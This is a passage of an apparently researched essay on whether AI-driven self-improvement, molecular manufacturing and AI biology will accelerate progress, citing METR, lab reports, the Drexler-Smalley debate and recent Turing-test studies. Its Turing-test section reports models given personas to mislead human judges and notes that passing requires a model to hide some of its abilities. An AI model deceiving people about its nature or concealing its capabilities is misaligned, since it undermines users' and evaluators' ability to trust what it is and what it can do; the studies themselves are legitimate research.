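Thorstad's other main objection concerns bottlenecks. AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for the computers. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting and nobody can shorten the wait, the project can never go more than five times as fast, even if the thinking takes no time.

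AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, shows how this works on a small scale. According to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of the code for training Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened training by about 1 percent. That piece must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent.

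Davidson replies that researchers who are short of computing power can run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. Each experiment also needs less computing power as algorithms improve. How much this helps depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate in 2025 from data on four AI companies. In one version of their model, more labour could largely make up for scarce computing power, but in the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models, it could hardly do so at all.

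OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. These answers suggest that the researchers valued the agents highly and would give up staff more readily than computing power. Anthropic also expects computing power to remain important, and in its scenario of full self-improvement, which The Decoder describes, it is the only limit left on the pace of progress.

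### What AI does in AI research

People often conflate three claims about the present: that AI helps with AI research, that it makes the research faster, and that the faster research produces AI that speeds it up further. Only the third claim describes Good's intelligence explosion.

AI clearly helps with AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's research Claude does, based on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

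On more than 90 percent of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or played a larger role, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain a rise this large, but leading 26 percent of the work doesn't mean producing 26 percent of the progress, since a model may lead many routine jobs and few important ones.

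OpenAI's figures show that its agents help more with some research tasks than others. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the agents could finish alone rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

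Choosing what to study matters more than any of these jobs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's. Claude did as well as the researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

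None of these systems can yet do the whole job. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind's flagship model that month, solved only about half of the tasks in one of the company's internal tests, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). People at Google DeepMind were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

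These results are strong evidence that AI cannot yet replace AI researchers. They are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a model that cannot direct research may still let human researchers try many more ideas.

### Whether research has become faster

Researchers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds them up. *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers completed 245 tasks on projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they thought the tools had made them 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

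METR has since measured AI progress by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, and it published its findings on 5 November 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

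METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, without AI's contribution Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly, because progress sped up in October 2025, when Claude was leading almost none of Anthropic's research. METR accepted that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. But according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that a burst of hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

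Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

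METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to mark, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but they are compatible with its own estimate. If staff work took up 55 percent of the time behind each advance and experiments the rest, making the staff 12 times faster would only double the company's pace.

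By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google DeepMind safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research and development. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but iXBT reports that about 88 percent of changes still needed human work.

The company's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30 percent increase in the rate was not statistically significant, but it matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. A few months of data can't distinguish a speed-up of that size from chance, so the result doesn't rule out an acceleration.

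At the end of November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave self-improvement much more credit. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times it was driving the recent leap in the company's models, including Argon. In October the company had said that Argon was above the previous trend because of more investment and computing power.

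According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu also credited investments made six or seven months earlier, said there had been no sudden change and did not explain how the self-improvement worked. The October report may be slightly out of date, but it deserves more trust because it contains measurements, while Kavukcuoglu offered none and was promoting new products.

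### Whether the extra speed feeds on itself

Good's intelligence explosion requires more than a doubling of speed at one company. Faster research must produce better models, which make research faster again, and the gains must be large enough to keep *f* below 1. A tool can speed up research once without starting this loop, as computers did in chip design, where people still had to find most of the ideas.

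With a loop of this kind, the line on a graph of progress would keep getting steeper. Rodriguez describes METR's graph as a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, which fits a single boost equally well. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A loop would produce such a rise, but the change is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Nobody has enough data yet to estimate *f*.

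The best evidence for a loop is that progress has been fast while models have done a growing share of the work. METR also looked for anything that would stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms, and found no significant obstacle. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information. Ideas could also get harder to find for several years before progress visibly slowed, so diminishing returns might not show within 12 months.

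According to iXBT, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full self-improvement would begin in 3 to 12 months. Staff at these companies know things that outsiders don't, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Independent forecasters have tended to underestimate how much AI would speed up progress. thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that before seeing Anthropic's data, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

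## From intelligence to control of matter and life

A computer that had improved itself a thousandfold could design a medicine or a bridge, but someone would still have to make it and find out whether it worked. The forecasters of 2000 expected computers to overcome this limit through two technologies. Biotechnology would let them rewrite living things, and nanotechnology would let them build objects out of molecules, including the equipment for building more.

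### Drexler's route to molecular factories

Chemists usually mix trillions of molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random, so they have little control over which part of a large molecule reacts. If the molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, they can seldom replace a particular one. Drexler proposed holding the large molecule still and bringing a reactive one up against the chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there.

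Cells already do something similar. A ribosome, one of the molecular machines in every cell, links amino acids into proteins in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler took this as proof that programmable molecular machines are possible, and he planned to work up from it in stages:

1. Biochemists learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes and fit together as simple machines.
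2. These machines build better ones from tougher materials, because proteins stop working when they dry out and cook when they get hot.
3. Some of the tougher machines are assemblers. An assembler follows a program and adds a few atoms at a time to an object until it is complete.
4. Assemblers build more assemblers.

The fourth stage is essential because atoms are so small. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² of them. One assembler that took a million steps a second and added two atoms at each step would need about 800 million years to build a gram of diamond. Seven trillion assemblers could do it in an hour, and a single assembler that copied itself would reach that number after 43 doublings.

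Self-copying should also make the products cheap. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares an assembler to a potato, which contains intricate molecular machinery but costs less than a dollar a pound because it can make more potatoes given soil, water, air and sunlight.

In 1986 Drexler expected all this to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036. He later called the goal "molecular manufacturing", because others had begun to use "nanotechnology" for much more ordinary work. He also replaced the free-roaming assembler with a desktop factory, in which conveyors carry molecular parts to fixed machines that join them. Such a factory could still build another factory. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that promotes the idea, expects one to need electricity, a cooling system and a simple raw material such as natural gas or propane.

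### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never". He argued that a machine could control a chemical reaction only by controlling every atom near it. Each atom would need its own mechanical finger, and since the fingers are also made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would often fail to come off in the right place.

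Drexler replied in an open letter, which Baum (2003) published with three further letters in Chemical & Engineering News under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and, like enzymes and ribosomes, did not need them. The atoms in a molecule are bonded to one another, so a machine only has to position the molecule as a whole.

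In response to the comparison with enzymes, Smalley agreed that they do precise chemistry, but said that they do it in water and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel or copper. He asked which liquid Drexler would use instead, or whether he really believed that such chemistry could work with dry surfaces in a vacuum.

In the factory Drexler proposed, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, whereas in a liquid they meet by random motion. He believed that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. With well-chosen ingredients, he expected a million steps a second, each as reliable as a switching operation in a computer.

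Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He also thought the list of reactions reliable enough to use would be "very, very short". He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots.

Drexler won the argument about fingers, since he had never proposed them. His allies Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle added in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Smalley's objections concern positioned chemistry, not self-copying. But Smalley's attack on the idea of a machine that could make anything was partly justified, because Drexler had promised in his book that assemblers would build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler denied that his proposal included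 a universal assembler. Smalley's point about the short list was much stronger, and in 2003 Drexler could answer it only with calculations.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review of American nanotechnology policy, did not settle the dispute. Its reviewers wrote that a molecular factory would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. They reported arguments from Drexler's side that such factories could eventually meet these requirements, but did not endorse them. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the reviewers found the reliability of such systems very hard to predict and called for experiments.

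### Chemistry by pushing

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that has published papers with Freitas and Merkle, carried out those experiments about twenty years later. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and maps single atoms by measuring the tiny current between the tip and the surface. CBN reversed this arrangement. The moving part is a flat silicon chip, and tall molecules standing on the opposite surface serve as the tips. The researchers use each molecule both to image the chip and to react with it.

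Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to put carbon on silicon, in a vacuum at −269 °C:

1. They cover the silicon with hydrogen and knock off two chosen hydrogen atoms with electrical pulses, which leaves two reactive spots.
2. They strip a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule and so expose a pair of carbon atoms.
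3. They line the tool up with the spots, turn off the voltage and push the surfaces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time, until the tool has reacted.
4. When they pull back, the carbon stays on the silicon and its bond to the tool breaks.

They placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also placed one pair on top of another to make a chain of four atoms, the longest so far.

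Smalley would have asked how often the wrong reaction happens. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that on bare silicon the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon by replacing one germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs, and the new tool removed silicon every time. Drexler had told Smalley to expect this, because a chemist who gets the wrong product can change the ingredients.

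| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

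These results are good for chemistry but poor for manufacturing. The four carbon operations in the table, done in order, build a structure of eight atoms, and at the success rates shown, the whole sequence would work about 70 percent of the time. A million-step process would have a 90 percent chance of finishing without a mistake only if no more than about one step in ten million failed. Even 163 successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 2 percent.

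Cells solve this problem by checking their work. Drexler noted that some cells make fewer than one error in 100 billion operations when they copy DNA, but only because they proofread the copy. Blue and colleagues have begun to do this too. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they saw it in the next image and removed it.

So Smalley was wrong to think that precise chemistry needs a liquid, but so far he has been right about the short list. The company can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add carbon in pairs. Each tool molecule works once, and then the researchers must find another. Even Biostasis, a newsletter for people who hope that molecular machines will one day revive frozen bodies, calls the distance from these results to repairing a brain "enormous".

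Nobody has built a moving part this way, let alone an assembler. Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) describes free software from Drexler for designing such parts, including a tiny gear that exists only in simulations because chemists can't make it. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s, a decade with three years left, molecular assembly would help fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease.

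### Lanier on programmable flesh

Lanier was willing to suppose that the machinery would arrive. He described biotechnology as an attempt to "make flesh into a computer", and nanotechnology as the same attempt with materials. He argued that if either succeeded, it would be limited by the quality of the software controlling it. DNA might allow almost any change to a living thing, but designing and thoroughly checking a particular change would remain "immensely difficult", just as writing reliable software was.

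He thought the trouble had already started in biotechnology, where companies were building useful databases and models, but each worked in its own "bubble" and expected everyone else to meet its requirements. No giant electronic brain was collecting biological knowledge, and sleep-deprived researchers would keep moving data between bubbles by hand until somebody wrote software that could do it.

Lanier then considered what would happen if "super-nanobots" did spread everywhere, and gave three likely outcomes. They might run old software such as Linux. They might evolve, but only as fast as natural microbes, and so do little new for millions of years. Or they might soon do new things but depend on people to direct them. He concluded that humans would be in control in every case.

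That conclusion doesn't follow. A computer virus runs on old software and can still spread beyond its author's control, and natural microbes cause epidemics without evolving into anything new. The list also leaves out machines that do new things by themselves, the case Joy feared. Lanier excluded it because he thought nobody could write the software, so the list adds nothing to his earlier argument.

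Lanier made better use of Joy's other fear, that people would misuse biotechnology. As he read Joy's scenario, the danger comes from cheap, fast software for predicting and guiding changes to living things. Without it, biotechnology would be much less potent. Bad software would therefore make dangerous projects expensive, along with welcome ones such as greatly extending life. Lanier called the flaws that drive computer users crazy "the best insurance our species has". He himself feared that only the richest people could afford the benefits, and that they might eventually become almost a separate species.

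Kurzweil answered that steadily falling prices would soon make all such technologies almost free, citing information on the web as an example. The comparison is weak, because copying a web page costs nothing, while much of the price of a new medicine covers trials and failed drugs. But old medicines become cheap once their patents run out, so prices may fall as Kurzweil predicted, only more slowly.

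### What has happened to the software of biology

Designing proteins, Drexler's first stage, is the best test of Lanier's argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape determines what it does. In 1986 nobody could predict how a long chain would fold, and Drexler reported that some biochemists had given up hope of designing proteins soon. He thought design was easier than prediction, because designers could choose chains that fold predictably.

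He was right, but it took a long time. The biochemist David Baker's group designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature in 2003, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins accurately in 2020. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind (Manyika, 2026, *Introductory Notes*). Drexler wrote in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that machine learning had removed the obstacle after 40 years of disappointing progress, but that the chain of developments still needed "remains long".

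General-purpose models can now do some of this work too. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, although specialized models helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose candidates. Many drugs work by attaching to a target, and when the researchers had laboratories test the proteins against five targets, about 11 percent attached.

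A failure rate of 89 percent does little to support Lanier here, because laboratories can test many designs cheaply. If each design independently has an 11 percent chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.89²⁰). The same failure rate would be unacceptable in bridge design.

Lanier's bubbles have also become less of a problem. He expected tired researchers to carry information between them, but OpenAI's biology model can now do some of that work because it can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. The model passed 75 percent of a test of biological data analysis, so researchers still need to check its results.

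Lanier treated designing a change and vetting it as one difficulty, but AI has made design far easier without doing the same for vetting. Besides attaching to its target, a protein drug must avoid affecting other proteins, survive in the body, avoid provoking the immune system and be possible to manufacture. All of this can still be tested together only in patients.

Success in design has not spread from medicine to the rest of industry either. A commenter on the post *Drexler's Nanotech Software* asks why protein engineering never took over manufacturing as people had expected. Companies that split water to make hydrogen, for example, still use the rare metal iridium instead of engineered enzymes. The commenter argues that better designs for later stages are of little use until somebody explains this.

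### One drug's timetable

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs, shows how much time AI can save. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, took the drug on 9 September 2026. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. The dates below are approximate.

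| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 months |
| Laboratory and animal tests before Phase 1 | February 2021 to February 2022 | 12 months |
| Phase 1, for safety, and preparing Phase 2 | February 2022 to June 2023 | 16 months |
| Phase 2, for signs of benefit, and preparing Phase 3 | June 2023 to September 2026 | 39 months |
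| Phase 3 and the regulators' decision | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 36 to 48 months |

Insilico estimates that the first stage normally takes two and a half to four years, which would mean AI saved one to two and a half years. The whole process will still take ten or eleven years. Even if the AI had finished its part in an afternoon, the total would still have been about nine years.

But much of the remaining time has little to do with biology. In the main Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for just 12 weeks. Insilico's researchers reported in Nature Medicine that lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. Most of the 39 months were spent finding patients, analysing results and arranging the next trial, all of which could be done faster with better organization.

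AI could also save time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since about nine in ten that enter human trials never reach the market. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2 only about 40 percent did, which is typical. The sample was small, but the results suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules and was no better than people at predicting which ones would work.

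### How far biology can be hurried

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for much faster progress in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He meant AI that does a biologist's whole job, including planning experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

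Amodei argued that most progress in biology comes from a small number of broad discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that scientists could have made many of them years earlier. He therefore expected a huge supply of talented researchers to make such discoveries perhaps ten times as fast. He accepted that cells and animals grow at their own speed, that some experiments must wait for others, and that data, human institutions and the laws of physics set limits. But he thought intelligence would provide ways around many of these limits over time.

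A tenfold speed-up would cut rentosertib's ten or eleven years to about 13 months. Final trials for this disease usually follow each patient for a year, because lungs scar slowly, so one trial would take almost all of those 13 months. Amodei can reply that he was predicting the rate of discovery, not the time each drug takes, and laboratories could indeed make ten times as many discoveries and develop them in parallel. But a medicine discovered in the first year would still reach patients around the tenth. To get a century's worth of treatments to patients within a decade, AI would have to shorten the trials as well.

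AI might speed up clinical trials by finding better drugs. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei thought trials are slow largely because most drugs have weak effects that are hard to measure.

The Covid vaccines show how fast testing can go under favourable conditions. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after receiving the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorized it about eleven months later, in December. Design took less than 1 percent of that time, even in an emergency when governments were paying and regulators were working as quickly as they could. The trial ended quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months, whereas a trial of a treatment for ageing would take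 longer to produce results.

Work outside medicine also requires mined materials and energy. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that new mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Permits and finance account for part of that delay, so it could shrink. The laws of chemistry set a firmer limit on energy savings. Making a kilogram of aluminium from its ore takes at least 6 kilowatt-hours, and good smelters use about 13, so no amount of intelligence could do much more than halve the electricity needed.

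### Laboratories and robots

Automated laboratories remove one of the delays, the time people spend doing experiments by hand. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 planned materials in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes. Other chemists examined the data and disputed that any were new. The robots mixed and heated the powders well enough, but the software analyzed some of the results incorrectly, so this was also a failure of vetting.

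A later project used AI on a better-understood problem. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, working through an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of producing a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds of about 6,000 each, but each new round had to wait until the previous round's reactions had finished and the machines had measured them. Automation makes each round far larger but only somewhat shorter, so it helps more with reactions that take hours than with studies of patients that take years.

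Robots that can work outside such carefully arranged rooms have also improved. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though the robots did not always succeed. Moravec expected seeing and moving to be harder for computers than reasoning, and so far he has been right.

Better software can reach every suitable robot overnight, but the robots have to be built first. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles every eight years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles in less than two. Growth could be much faster if robots did most of the work of building robots and the factories that make them. That would be Drexler's fourth stage with ordinary machines and no new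 chemistry. Drexler now thinks advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects to his molecular factories, and that those factories matter less than they might seem to.

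## Whether the prediction needs a theory of mind as information

Every step of the prediction so far is a claim about what machines can do. Lanier thought these claims followed from the outlook in the first four of the six beliefs he listed, which concern reality, people, experience and creativity. If the prediction depends on that outlook, a philosophical argument against the outlook could refute it. Otherwise, whether the prediction is right depends on engineering, whatever minds turn out to be.

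### Reality and people as information

The first belief is that patterns of information are the best way to understand everything. Lanier traced it to the founders of computing and had found it attractive in the early days of computer graphics, when a machine that could display any image seemed to contain all images already. He objected that nobody can build a computer that behaves like the ideal ones in the theory, so the theory does not fully describe even computers. He also argued that a computer is only a computer to people who know how to use it, and doubted that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater.

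Both objections may be sound, but the prediction doesn't depend on a theory of everything. Weather forecasters can calculate tomorrow's rain without believing that rain is made of information. Similarly, an engineer who wants a machine to design drugs only has to believe that a computer can find good designs.

The second belief, that people are nothing more than patterns of information, is more closely related to the prediction, because Kurzweil planned to get his software by copying the brain's methods. But his plan depends only on the narrower claim that human intelligence comes from a kind of information processing that engineers can reproduce. Someone could accept that claim and still think there is more to people than their intelligence.

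Someone can also hold this outlook without accepting the prediction. In a 2002 mailing list message, Jacques Du Pasquier reported that Dennett, replying to Lanier on Edge, had called it a foolish fantasy to expect physical immortality soon through cell repair, because that expectation badly underestimated the complexity of life. The report is second-hand and covers only one part of the prediction. But if it is accurate, a philosopher Lanier considered a leading voice of the outlook rejected that part for practical reasons much like Lanier's own.

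### Turing's game and Lanier's objection

Lanier's main argument against the second belief concerns the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

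Turing predicted that, around the year 2000, interrogators would identify a machine no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. People often treat these figures as the pass mark for his test, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that they were never part of it.

Lanier says Turing held that a machine that passes the Turing test has earned the moral and intellectual status of a person. The moral part is Lanier's addition, since Turing offered the test as a criterion for thinking. Lanier objected that a machine can pass either because it has become more like a person or because the person has become less intelligent and less human.

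He thought the second was happening every day. Americans borrowed money they didn't need, he wrote, because the simple programs that calculated their credit ratings rewarded it. In his words, "we make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart". He also thought that people who believed in artificial intelligence were more willing to put up with bad software, such as the Microsoft Word features that guessed what the user wanted to type.

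Lanier was right that the result of the test depends on the judge as well as the machine, but his example is poor. Borrowers do not mistake a credit-rating program for a person. They adapt to it because the lender has money they want, and they would adapt to a foolish bank manager for the same reason. The objection also applies only where a judge can lower the standard. It does not apply to chess, for example, where Kasparov had every reason to play his best against Deep Blue and still lost.

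### What recent Turing tests found

Lanier expected a program to win the substantial cash prize in the annual Loebner contest within a few years. Kurzweil, who had served on its prize committee, replied that the contest was only a "narrow" Turing test, because its conversations covered only particular subjects. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), the contest ended in 2019 without awarding either of its larger prizes.

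Language models have done much better. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then choose the human. The 284 participants were students in San Diego and paid volunteers online. Some models received only basic instructions, while others also received a "persona" telling them to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They later ran a 15-minute version with new participants.

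Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely. They set no time limit and also ran the original game, in which a man imitates a woman. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study in Finland, predicted that the local language and culture would give a model away, but its judges did no better than chance.

| Experiment | Who was pretending | Games | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|
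| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 65% |
| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | ELIZA | 133 | 77% |
| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 150 | 41% |
| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | ELIZA | 95 | 83% |
| Temtsin and colleagues, no limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 37 | 97% |
| Temtsin and colleagues, no limit | a man imitating a woman | 37 | 43% |
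| *Cultural Competence in Context* | a language model | 36 | 47% |

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed in other experiments. Their own data give this little support, because game length had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. Their games against the machine also lasted 14 minutes on average, slightly less than Jones and Bergen's longer version. The results more likely differ because Temtsin and colleagues used an older model and told it to write in formal language.

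Their man-and-woman game is still valuable because it provides the benchmark Turing asked for. Judges were wrong 57 percent of the time when a man imitated a woman. With a persona, GPT-4.5 misled judges 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 misled them 59 percent of the time. Both reached the benchmark, although the comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants.

It seems odd that a machine could look more human than people do, and *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) treats human performance below 50 percent as a sign that an experiment has gone wrong. Jones and Bergen instead attribute such results to judges comparing each partner with their own idea of a person, which a model can fit better than a real person does. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something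 was one of the best clues that a partner was human.

To pass the test, a model therefore has to hide some of its abilities, which is almost the reverse of what Lanier feared. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that raw intelligence is no longer the issue.

Lanier's two explanations can also be tested against each other. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to questions about short stories involving things like irony and deception. They showed judges one human answer and one AI answer, and asked which was which. More than 3,800 people took part. GPT-5's answers were harder for people to spot than GPT-4's, but a simple statistical model could still identify which answers were GPT-5's with 92.5 percent accuracy, using features such as typing errors and punctuation.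 GPT-5 was also a much better judge than the people were.

So people missed differences that were still there, which supports Lanier's point that a pass can reflect the judge's limits. But overlooking punctuation does not mean someone has become less intelligent, and the clues had little to do with ability.

The result also depends on the kind of conversation. In speech, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that listeners judged each system to be human at most 38 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real speakers of English. A Turing test can show whether a machine can pass for a person in a particular kind of conversation, but it is a poor measure of whether machines have surpassed people, because a machine can fail the test by knowing more than a person would.

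### The circle of empathy

The third belief Lanier criticized was that subjective experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter. He imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around the things that deserve empathy, respect and rights, roughly as equals. Things outside the circle matter less. He said liberals generally want to widen the circle and conservatives want to narrow it, and he asked whether computers might one day belong inside.

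He thought no argument could settle this. He compared attempts to prove that a computer could have experiences to old attempts to prove that God exists, and expected some future Kant to show that they were futile. Everyone has to draw the circle somewhere, so he concluded that where to draw it is ultimately a matter of faith. He left computers out and said openly that he did so on faith, though he also had practical, aesthetic and political reasons.

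Lanier recalled arguing about experience with Dennett, who would typically say it was an illusion produced by one part of a machine modelling the rest. Lanier would answer that even an illusion is an experience. Dennett later rejected the idea that he denied consciousness, writing in a 2018 reply to the philosopher Galen Strawson in The New York Review of Books that of course it exists, but "it just isn't what most people think it is". Fewer people may therefore have held the third belief, as Lanier worded it, than he supposed.

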